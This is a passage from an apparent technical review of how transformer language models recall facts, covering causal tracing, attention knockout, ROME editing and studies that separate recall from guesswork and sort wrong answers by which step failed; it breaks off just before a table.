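Some individual traces differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", which already identifies the company. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is "Madame". In that last case, the model may have predicted the place from her French title rather than recalled where she died. In another trace, no part of the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

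The same early and late sites appeared in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In both models, attention in the first few layers was more active at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

A state that can restore the answer must contain useful information, but causal tracing doesn't show how the model uses that information to produce the right word. The state at the end of "Beats Music" might contain the company's owner, its industry and its home country, so a later step has to select the owner.

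Geva and colleagues studied this selection with attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information between two positions. A head's weights come from scores $s_{ij}$ that it computes for each pair of positions, plus a mask $M_{ij}$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\,s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}$$

Setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes $a_{ij}$ zero, so position $i$ receives nothing directly from position $j$ in that layer. The researchers blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could have reached position $i$ just before it. They used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

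Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in middle to upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, which would take a probability of 0.50 down to 0.20. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the layers that mattered were earlier. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. The order was the same when the prompt put the relation before the subject.

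To find out what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens. This method treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one and passes it through the output layer:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,x_i^{\ell})$$

The matrix $E$ gives each word in the vocabulary a score, and ranking the words by score shows what the model associates with a subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state at the end of "Iron Man" gives high ranks to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the Indonesian president, the top words include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which are wrong associations.

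The researchers measured this subject enrichment with an attributes rate. This is the share of the state's 50 top-ranked words that also appear among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far higher than at the other positions they compared. The average of the name's input vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the associations come from later processing. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs from ten consecutive early layers, the rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

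The logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, whose states the network never passes directly to the output layer. Part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from the approximation improving. But the knockout results don't depend on that, and the 88% fall comes from comparing readings at the same layer.

### Where attention selects the answer

The last step, attribute extraction, happens at the final position. Geva and colleagues read the update that each attention sublayer adds there in the same way, and counted an extraction when the top-ranked word matched the model's prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention sublayer did this for 68.2% of the facts, mainly in the upper layers, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%.

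Just before attention extracted the answer from the subject's state, the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average. Attention must therefore use the relation to select the answer over hundreds of higher-ranked words, rather than copy the top one. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention sublayers a version of the subject's state from before the MLPs had finished adding to it, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

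Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token help restore a damaged answer. This doesn't show that those MLPs retrieve the answer. Experiments with attention knockout and the logit lens showed that later attention layers select the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues say their method tests where information propagates, whereas causal tracing tests where it is located. The MLPs could make a fact available at the subject without it reaching the output.

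The division isn't complete, because attention seems to store some facts as well as move information supplied by MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. The check is approximate because it applies the weights to the name's raw vectors rather than to the enriched states that the heads receive.

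The model recalled all the facts correctly, but for almost a third of them the researchers found no attention update in which the answer ranked first. One possible reason is that the model can output the right word even if that word doesn't rank first in any single update.

### Adding up partial signals

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models often produce the answer by adding up several weak signals. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. The output layer is close to linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP added to a given word's score before softmax. They could also divide a head's contribution among the tokens it attended to.

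This separated the heads into three groups. Subject heads draw mostly on the subject and boost its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For example, they boost "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads draw mostly on the relation and boost many words of the right type, such as country names, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. Much like relation heads, the MLPs at the final position boost many words of the right type.

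In one mixed head, adding the subject and relation parts of the output changes which word ranks first. With the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation part adds 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball", so on its own it would rank the wrong word first. The subject part adds 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word. In the head's total output, "basketball" scores 1.43 and "games" 1.35.

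Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that has to decide whether a number is divisible by six. It could memorise all the multiples of six, or it could give one point for divisibility by two and another for divisibility by three, and answer yes if the total is more than 1.5. The second method works because a number is divisible by six exactly when it passes both tests. The number 12 gets two points, so the network answers yes, while 9 gets only one, so it answers no.

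Across the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score, and they vary with the relation. Removing the direct contribution of the relation heads increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 710% for questions about which country a landmark is in, but by only 11% for questions about the main nutrient in a food.

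If this account is right, incorrect words should also rank highly when the model answers correctly, and they do. For the country of the Colosseum, Pythia-2.8b ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country with no special link to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where it stands. If the subject's contribution were weaker, a wrong country might well come first. That would produce the plausible wrong names typical of the long tail, but Chughtai and colleagues studied only prompts for which the correct answer was already among the ten highest-scoring words.

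Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject, which makes the relation's contribution easy to miss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, added noise to the relation instead. In GPT-2 XL, only the last token of the relation had a large effect. Restoring a sublayer's output there recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points across layers, compared with at most 0.06 elsewhere. But this token was also the last token of the prompt, where a large effect was bound to appear. The logit lens provides better evidence: words that fit the relation became steadily more prominent at that position up to about layer 36, and blocking MLPs there reduced the number of these words much more than blocking attention did. MLPs therefore seem to add attributes at the subject and candidate answers at the final position.

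The signals are harder to separate in a larger model. Chughtai and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9b that attended only to the relation but still boosted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head boosted the same sports for every player. Evidently, information about the player had first moved to the word "sport", where the head picked it up. The researchers also describe the boundaries between their three groups of heads as somewhat arbitrary. The answers to most of their prompts are common words, such as the names of countries and sports.

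The circuit that Chughtai and colleagues describe leads from the subject to the object, and no matching circuit leads back. They suggest that this partly explains why a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A", although they call their evidence for this indirect.

### What successful editing does and doesn't prove

If a middle-layer MLP stores a fact, changing that MLP should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single matrix. It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. Let $k_*$ be the key that the model produces at the end of "Space Needle", and let $v_*$ be a value chosen to make it answer "Paris". ROME replaces $W$ with

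$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ now gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur and limits the disturbance to other memories. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit. The researchers took results like this as support for the view that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

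Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best in the layers that causal tracing picks out. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The usual editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to lie elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact they then edited several layers in turn, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer:

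$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raised the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 would score about 0.90. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

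Some of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task copied causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the true fact as the target.

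Hase and colleagues still value causal tracing for showing where hidden states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, but they treat where to change the model's weights as a separate question. They credit the method with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. To explain why edits succeed in so many places, they hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong change in one layer may override what many others contributed.

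Meng and colleagues had already allowed for some of this flexibility by conjecturing that any middle MLP could hold any fact. But edits also worked outside the middle layers, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the original fact was stored where the edit was made. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites this finding as a reason to test edits separately from tracing in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

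The same caution applies to long-tail failures. If changing layer 6 makes a model correctly answer a question about an obscure person, the original fault may have been at layer 6, or the change may have overridden a fault somewhere else. A repair is evidence of a fault in a particular place only if comparable changes elsewhere don't work just as well.

Edits at the subject can also change more than the intended fact. Liu and colleagues found that after ROME changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model gave answers connected with Britain to questions about his wife and other relationships. They argue that the edit takes effect at the end of his name, before the model has identified the relation in the prompt.

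### Qwen and other departures from the pattern

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the main tests on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly answered prompts. The models come from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, plus a group labelled DeepSeek. This last group consists of distilled versions of Qwen or LLaMA, so it isn't independent evidence about how DeepSeek's own large models work.

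GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar pattern, in which restoring early MLPs at the last subject token brings back much of the answer. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention sublayers at that token also had a large effect. A DeepSeek model built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA. Distillation therefore seems to largely preserve how the base model recalls facts.

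The results of a second test only partly matched the first. The researchers restored a state at the subject's last token but cut out the attention or MLP sublayer where the effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the restored probability disappeared.

| Model | Loss after cutting attention | Loss after cutting an MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
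| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the two models where it was expected to matter most. According to the researchers, this is because information can take another route when one attention layer is missing, but nothing replaces an MLP's contribution.

They put more trust in a third test. It removes the outputs of five consecutive layers and counts how many of the model's 50 top-ranked words are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing early attention lowered this count substantially in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and DeepSeek models, and removing early MLPs did so in GPT-2 XL and the smallest LLaMA. However, the count measures words related to the subject in general, so it is better evidence about enrichment than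 about recall of the requested fact. Together, the tests are good evidence that early attention has a larger role in Qwen, but weaker evidence that it replaces the MLPs.

Some models also differ from the rest of their family. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and removing it caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen were inconsistent. If one of these models gets a fact wrong, checking only its MLPs at the end of the subject's name could miss where enrichment failed.

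The researchers looked for a cause of the difference between the model families but didn't find one. The difference remained when they used only single-token subjects, so it can't be explained by early attention joining the pieces of a long name. MLP width, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size didn't distinguish models with one pattern from models with the other either. LLaMA and Qwen even use the same variant of attention, grouped-query attention. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from several design choices interacting with how each model was trained.

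## Do the published recall circuits apply to rare facts?

The published circuit describes how models recall facts about fairly well-known subjects. Models may use the same steps when they correctly answer questions about rare facts, but the main tracing studies didn't examine these cases separately, and some correct answers in their samples may not involve recall at all.

### How facts got into the samples

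Meng et al. and Geva et al. studied only facts that the model completed correctly. Their methods more or less require this, because a model that gets a fact wrong usually assigns little probability to the right answer, which leaves little for an intervention to change. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran et al. (2023) noted that researchers had hardly explored what happens inside a model when it makes a factual error.

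Selecting only correct answers also affects which rare facts are included. Models get most questions about rare facts wrong, so the few they answer correctly are unusual. The model may have stored those facts exceptionally well, or the answers may be easy to guess. For example, a model might correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or because Lindgren sounds like a Swedish name.

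Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that a correct answer isn't enough to show recall. They checked the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a standard sample in this research, for two kinds of shortcut. They tested for prompt bias by replacing the subject with a word such as "He" or "It". If the model's original answer was still among its ten most likely words, the rest of the prompt might have been enough to produce it. They tested for name bias by prompting the model for a city or country where the subject's name is common, and checking whether the original answer was in the top ten. They found possible prompt bias in 335 facts, possible name bias in 155 and both in another 20, for a total of 510.

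These filters show that a shortcut was available, but they don't show whether the model used it. The name test is especially hard to interpret. It applied to only 205 facts and flagged most of them, and GPT-2 XL might associate the name "Astrid Lindgren" with Sweden because it has stored who she is.

The researchers also looked up each subject's Wikipedia page views for 2019. About 365 of the facts have subjects with an average rate below 1,000, which they consider too obscure for GPT-2 XL to have probably memorised. This group overlaps with the 510 flagged facts:

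| Page views of the subject | Shortcut detected | No shortcut detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

The other 28 facts apparently have no page-view figure. Only 478 facts, or 40% of the sample, have a fairly popular subject and no detected shortcut. But shortcuts were almost as common for popular subjects (41%) as for unpopular ones (47%), so in this sample a fact's rarity is only weakly related to whether the model could have answered from a surface cue.

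For some facts, the model's answer hardly depended on the subject. For 22 of them, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely. Several of these prompts asked for a religion, and the model always answered "Islam". For another 37, the noise reduced the answer's probability by less than 40%. One of these prompts ended in "plays the sport of ice", which strongly suggests "hockey" whoever the subject is. Eight prompts contained the word "not", so "French" counted as a correct completion of "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the".

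### Four ways to complete a prompt

To find out whether recall looks different from guessing, Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for collecting examples of four kinds of completion. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each model needs its own examples because one model may have stored a fact that another guesses.

The researchers used three tests. The first is whether the model completes a fact at all, by giving a word of the right type, such as a place for a prompt about someone's birthplace. The second is whether it gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most likely words for at least five paraphrases. The third is whether the model could have relied on a surface cue, judged by the subject's popularity and by the shortcut filters, which detect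 prompt bias, name bias and answers that repeat part of the subject's name.

| Kind of completion | How the researchers collected examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real subjects with few page views; the answer appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" |
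| Heuristics | Invented subjects; a confident answer with one kind of shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact recall | Real subjects with over 1,000 page views; a confident, correct answer with no detected shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Only exact recall requires a correct answer. The guesswork examples include mistakes, such as "Russia" for Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin. The heuristics examples have no correct answer, because the people, towns and bands in them don't exist.

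The filters miss some shortcuts. With invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers that none of the filters accounted for. For instance, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers left these cases out of the heuristics group, but a model could make the same kind of association with a real but obscure person. The page-view threshold for exact recall is meant to exclude such cases.

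### Tracing each kind separately

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 completions of each kind. They divided the effect of restoring a state by how much the noise had lowered the answer's probability, so that confident answers wouldn't dominate the averages.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, the site Meng and colleagues had identified. For guesswork and generic text, the important states were in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position was decisive, although the subject's last token mattered more than for generic text. The two Llama models gave similar results.

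This supports the view that middle-layer MLPs help retrieve stored facts, since they matter when the model is probably recalling a fact but not when it is continuing ordinary prose. It also shows how a tracing study could find a peak at these MLPs in a sample where most answers don't follow that pattern. When the researchers traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall completions, 340 heuristics completions and 330 guesses, the average again peaked there, although two-thirds of the completions came from groups that had no such peak on their own.

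As a hypothetical example, suppose noise lowers the answer's probability by 60 percentage points in exact recall, and restoring a middle-layer state recovers half of that, or 30 points. In the other two groups, noise lowers it by only 5 points, and restoring the same state recovers a tenth of that, or half a point. In an equal mixture of the three groups, the average recovery is about 10 points, nearly all of it from exact recall. Dividing by the probability lost to noise reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, because the average of 50%, 10% and 10% is still 23%. In the actual mixture, the peak was also weaker after this adjustment but still visible.

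Saynova and colleagues' page-view and shortcut counts make it plausible that the earlier samples were mixtures, but the researchers don't claim to have proved it. They couldn't check the standard sample for guesswork because it has only one prompt per fact.

Attention knockout, which blocks the final position from reading other parts of the prompt, also separated the four kinds. These are the approximate drops in the predicted word's probability for GPT-2 XL, with the earlier figures from Geva and colleagues for comparison:

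| Completions | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Sample used by Geva and colleagues | up to 60% | 35% to 45% |

For exact recall, the answer depends more on the subject and less on the surrounding wording than Geva and colleagues found. Their figure of 60% is halfway between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier results averaged over the two.

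A guess still depends partly on the subject, but attention rarely extracts a clear answer from it. When the researchers read the attention updates with the logit lens, the predicted word ranked first much less often than it did for exact recall. They suggest that late MLPs at the final position raise the word's probability using information about both the relation and the subject. This would fit the account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which partial signals add up, with the subject contributing only a weak one.

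The heuristics result is harder to explain. To infer that someone with a Japanese name is Japanese, a model has to use the name, yet blocking attention to the name made little difference. Part of the reason is that this group combines two shortcuts with opposite effects. Blocking attention to the subject raised the answer's probability when the prompt alone suggested the answer, but lowered it slightly when the name did. Information about the name may also have reached the final position through other words, as Chughtai and colleagues saw in Pythia-6.9b. Saynova and colleagues say that these small effects need more analysis.

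The differences are consistent enough that a small neural network could be trained to identify the kind of completion from its tracing results at the first and last subject tokens and the last token of the prompt. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% expected by chance. In GPT-2 XL, generic text was the easiest to recognise (227 of 250 examples correct) and guesswork the hardest (138 of 250).

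These accuracies may be somewhat too high. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, so paraphrases of the same fact probably appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifier may also have picked up on something other than how the model reached its answer, such as how confident the model was.

### Why PRISM doesn't isolate rarity

The PRISM researchers used popularity to decide what counts as recall. The exact-recall examples all have popular subjects, the guesswork examples all have unpopular ones, and the subjects of the heuristics examples have never appeared in any training text. Comparing these groups therefore can't show that popularity changes how recall works.

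PRISM also excludes rare facts that the model has stored and answers correctly. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly named the birthplace of a person with 300 page views in every paraphrase. The exact-recall procedure would discard the fact because the person is too obscure, the guesswork procedure would discard it because the answers are too consistent, and the heuristics procedure uses only invented subjects. These criteria are reasonable for collecting clear examples of each kind of completion, but they leave out the facts needed to test whether the circuit extends to the long tail.

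The popularity threshold only roughly indicates which facts a model has stored, and it works better for GPT-2 XL than for current models. Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models have stored most rare facts but recall them less easily than popular ones.

The groups also differ in confidence. Models tend to give higher probabilities to facts they recall exactly, and a higher starting probability can make a trace look stronger. Adding 1 to a word's score before softmax raises its probability from 50% to about 73%, but from 1% to only about 2.7%, so the same internal signal can look large for one fact and negligible for another. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports the related problem that effects measured in probabilities overstate the importance of some tokens compared with others.

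The adjustment for the probability lost to noise partly controls for this, but Saynova and colleagues still found that their results depended on which completions they chose. Their main results come from the highest-probability completions in each group. When they traced a mixture of the lowest-probability completions instead, states at the last token of the prompt had larger effects. They suggest that their confidence test may need improving, or that models may work differently when they give an answer a low probability.

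### How much confidence alone changes a trace

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with the ordinary left-to-right models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Masked diffusion models fill in masked words using the text on both sides and generate an answer by revealing it gradually. For each model, Park and Jo traced the facts it answered correctly from the same standard set of 1,209.

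All four models had an early site in the early-to-middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. The peaks were lower in the diffusion models, and Park and Jo wanted to know whether lower confidence was the reason. They first divided each model's facts into thirds according to the probability it gave the right answer before any noise. This is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered at the peak:

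| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream-7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

The peak stayed at the same site in every third and was highest among the most confident answers. In the two ordinary models, the difference between the least and most confident thirds was modest, at about 13 percentage points in LLaMA-3 and 5 in Qwen2.5. The peak did not rise steadily with confidence, since in both models it was slightly lower in the middle third than in the least confident third. Results were similar for narrower probability ranges. In Qwen2.5, the peak was already 84% for answers with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 93% for answers above 0.9.

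If confidence has a similar effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, it would lower the peak for guesses somewhat but not remove it, so it is unlikely to be the only reason PRISM's guesses have no clear peak at the subject.

The comparison has limits, though. "Least confident" is relative, and for LLaMA-3 it includes answers with a probability of up to 0.60. In the narrower ranges, Park and Jo left out everything below 0.1 because dividing by a very small loss gives unstable results, but PRISM includes the model's second and third choices, some of which may fall below that limit. The breakdown by confidence also covers only the site at the subject, so it can't test Saynova and colleagues' finding that low confidence increases the effect at the last token of the prompt. And since the least confident third may contain more lucky guesses, some of the difference between the thirds may reflect recall rather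 than confidence.

Park and Jo then compared each diffusion model with its ordinary counterpart at equal levels of confidence. The diffusion model's peak was lower in every confidence range, with LLaDA reaching between 18% and 57% of LLaMA-3's peak and Dream between 41% and 72% of Qwen2.5's. They attribute this to recall being spread over more layers and positions in diffusion models. A weak peak for a rare fact therefore doesn't have to mean that the model failed to recall it. The model may have recalled the fact through many small contributions, none of which restores much of the answer by itself.

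Qwen2.5 and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, also had a smaller contribution from early attention. This fits the finding in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that early attention matters more in Qwen models, so any comparison of rare and common facts has to use the same model for both.

### Evidence from popularity itself

Yuksekgonul and colleagues varied the subject's popularity while keeping the question the same. They asked Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for the birth years of basketball players, and measured popularity by the number of site links in each player's Wikidata entry. They could predict a player's popularity from only the attention that the last token of the prompt paid to the player's name. The rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for held-out players in all three models.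 The models also tended to answer more confidently and accurately about players whose names contributed more through attention.

The relation never changed, so differences between relations can't explain this result. It suggests that the route from the subject to the final position carries more information when the subject is popular, which would fit one circuit working at different strengths. But the analysis combines correct and incorrect answers. Attention to obscure players may be weaker on average because the model gets more of them wrong, while for the few it gets right, attention may be as strong as it is for popular players. Obscure names may also split into more tokens, which could affect attention regardless of what the model has stored.

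Even if rare and common facts follow the same route, they may depend on different parts of the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided the MLP weights in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 into components and ranked them by curvature, which is roughly how sharply the model's average error rises when a component changes. Components used by many inputs rank higher than those used by only a few.

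The researchers then removed the low-ranking components. The model kept 93% to 99% of its original score when the question came with a text containing the answer, but only 74% to 86% when it had to answer from memory. Accuracy changed by only a few points for frequent relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell 78% from its original level for the chief executives of companies. Recall of rare facts may therefore depend more on weights that serve few other purposes, which would make it easier to disrupt.

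This evidence is indirect, since the order of the relations only roughly follows frequency and comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. The comparison is also between whole relations, which differ in more than how often their facts appear. If OLMo-2 answered few of the chief executive questions correctly to begin with, losing a handful of those answers would be enough for a 78% drop.

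When a model answers correctly by recalling a rare fact, the published circuit is a reasonable first hypothesis. We should expect the same early site at the subject's last token, perhaps with a lower peak because the model is less confident. If the model is guessing, the late layers at the end of the prompt probably matter more.

The standard sample already contains facts that could test this. GPT-2 XL correctly completes 193 facts that have an unpopular subject and no detected shortcut. Researchers could paraphrase those prompts and remove the facts for which the model's answer changes with the wording. They could then compare the rest with some of the 478 facts about popular subjects that the model completes with similar confidence. A missing peak among the rare facts would suggest that the model retrieves them by another route, while a peak at the same site would suggest that the circuit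 also handles rare facts the model recalls correctly.

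## Which step of recall fails when the answer is wrong?

Some wrong answers seem to occur because the right object never becomes prominent at the subject (an enrichment failure). Others seem to arise later, when the right object is prominent at the subject but the model selects something else (an extraction failure). Errors about obscure subjects are probably more often enrichment failures, but the evidence is indirect, and the proportions vary widely with the model and with the method of reading its internal states.

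### Sorting wrong answers by what the MLPs add

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the failing step in Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. They used about 80,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several phrasings each. They used only relations in which each subject has a single correct object.

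The researchers took the most likely capitalised token as the model's answer and marked it wrong if the correct object didn't begin with that token. They dropped any prompt for which none of the model's 50 most likely tokens was capitalised, so the three models had different sets of prompts.

For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to every MLP output at the subject's last token and noted the best rank that the correct object $o$ reached in any layer:

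$$\rho(o) = \min_{\ell}\; \mathrm{rank}_o\big(E\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(m_s^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $m_s^{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$'s MLP at the subject, and LayerNorm rescales it as the network does before its output layer. If the object reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, the researchers assumed that enrichment had worked and counted an extraction failure. Otherwise, they counted an enrichment failure. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models.

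Two of Llama-2's errors illustrate the difference between enrichment and extraction failures. It completed "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New" instead of "London". This is an enrichment failure because "London" never reached the top 320 tokens at the end of "Asprey". It completed "Darrell Nulisch originates from" with "Chicago" instead of "Dallas". This is an extraction failure because "Dallas" did reach the top 320 at the end of his name.

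| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The object reached the top 1% for the vast majority of correct answers, so the threshold separates most successes from many of the errors.

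This threshold is generous, however, because the object needs to rank in the top 1% in only one of 28 or 32 layers. If each layer ranked words at random and independently, an arbitrary word would meet the threshold in at least one of 32 layers about 28% of the time. Rankings in real layers are correlated, which lowers that figure, but the objects aren't arbitrary words. "Dallas" might rank fairly high after the name of any American musician, whether or not Llama-2 had stored anything about where Nulisch comes from. Some extraction failures may therefore involve facts that the model never learned.

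The test can also err in the other direction, because it covers only the subject's last token, which isn't always the one the model uses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that in the name of the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama-2 attends most to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr." The test would count an object that was prominent at "Oubre" but not at "Jr." as an enrichment failure.

Some of the answers scored as wrong may also not be errors. Yu and colleagues list six randomly drawn examples from Llama-2. In one, the model gives Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace as Russia, which is true, but the dataset gives Germany. In another, the prompt is that a Ukrainian magazine "is formed in", and the model continues with "April", a reasonable answer to a different question. Six examples are too few to estimate how common this is in the full set of 80,000.

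### Exchanging states with a less mistaken run

A low rank in the logit lens doesn't show that the MLPs caused an error, so Yu and colleagues also ran an intervention. It adapts causal tracing, which normally starts from a correct answer, to start from a wrong one. They first measured how strongly the model preferred its wrong answer $o'$ to the correct object $o$:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

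Then they added random noise to the subject and kept the roughly 71% of noise samples that lowered $y$. Finally, they swapped the output of a single sublayer between the two runs and measured how much $y$ changed.

The largest changes came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject's last token for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt for extraction failures. Because this test doesn't use the logit lens, the difference is better evidence than the ranks alone that the two groups are really distinct.

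It is less clear that recall broke down in these sublayers. The noise lowered $y$ from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. At 11.7 the wrong answer is about 120,000 times as likely as the right one, and at 2.3 it is still about ten times as likely, so the noise reduced the error but, on average, did not correct it.

Noise could lower the ratio without helping the model recall anything. If it hides the name "Darrell Nulisch", the model loses whatever led it to Chicago and must rely on the rest of the prompt, which may suit Dallas and Chicago about equally well. The ratio then falls because the wrong answer, Chicago, has lost support. A sublayer with a large effect in this test may therefore promote the wrong answer rather than fail to supply the right one.

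### How strongly the subject is tied to each answer

Yu and colleagues then checked whether the two groups differ in ways that don't depend on the internal classification. These are averages over the three models:

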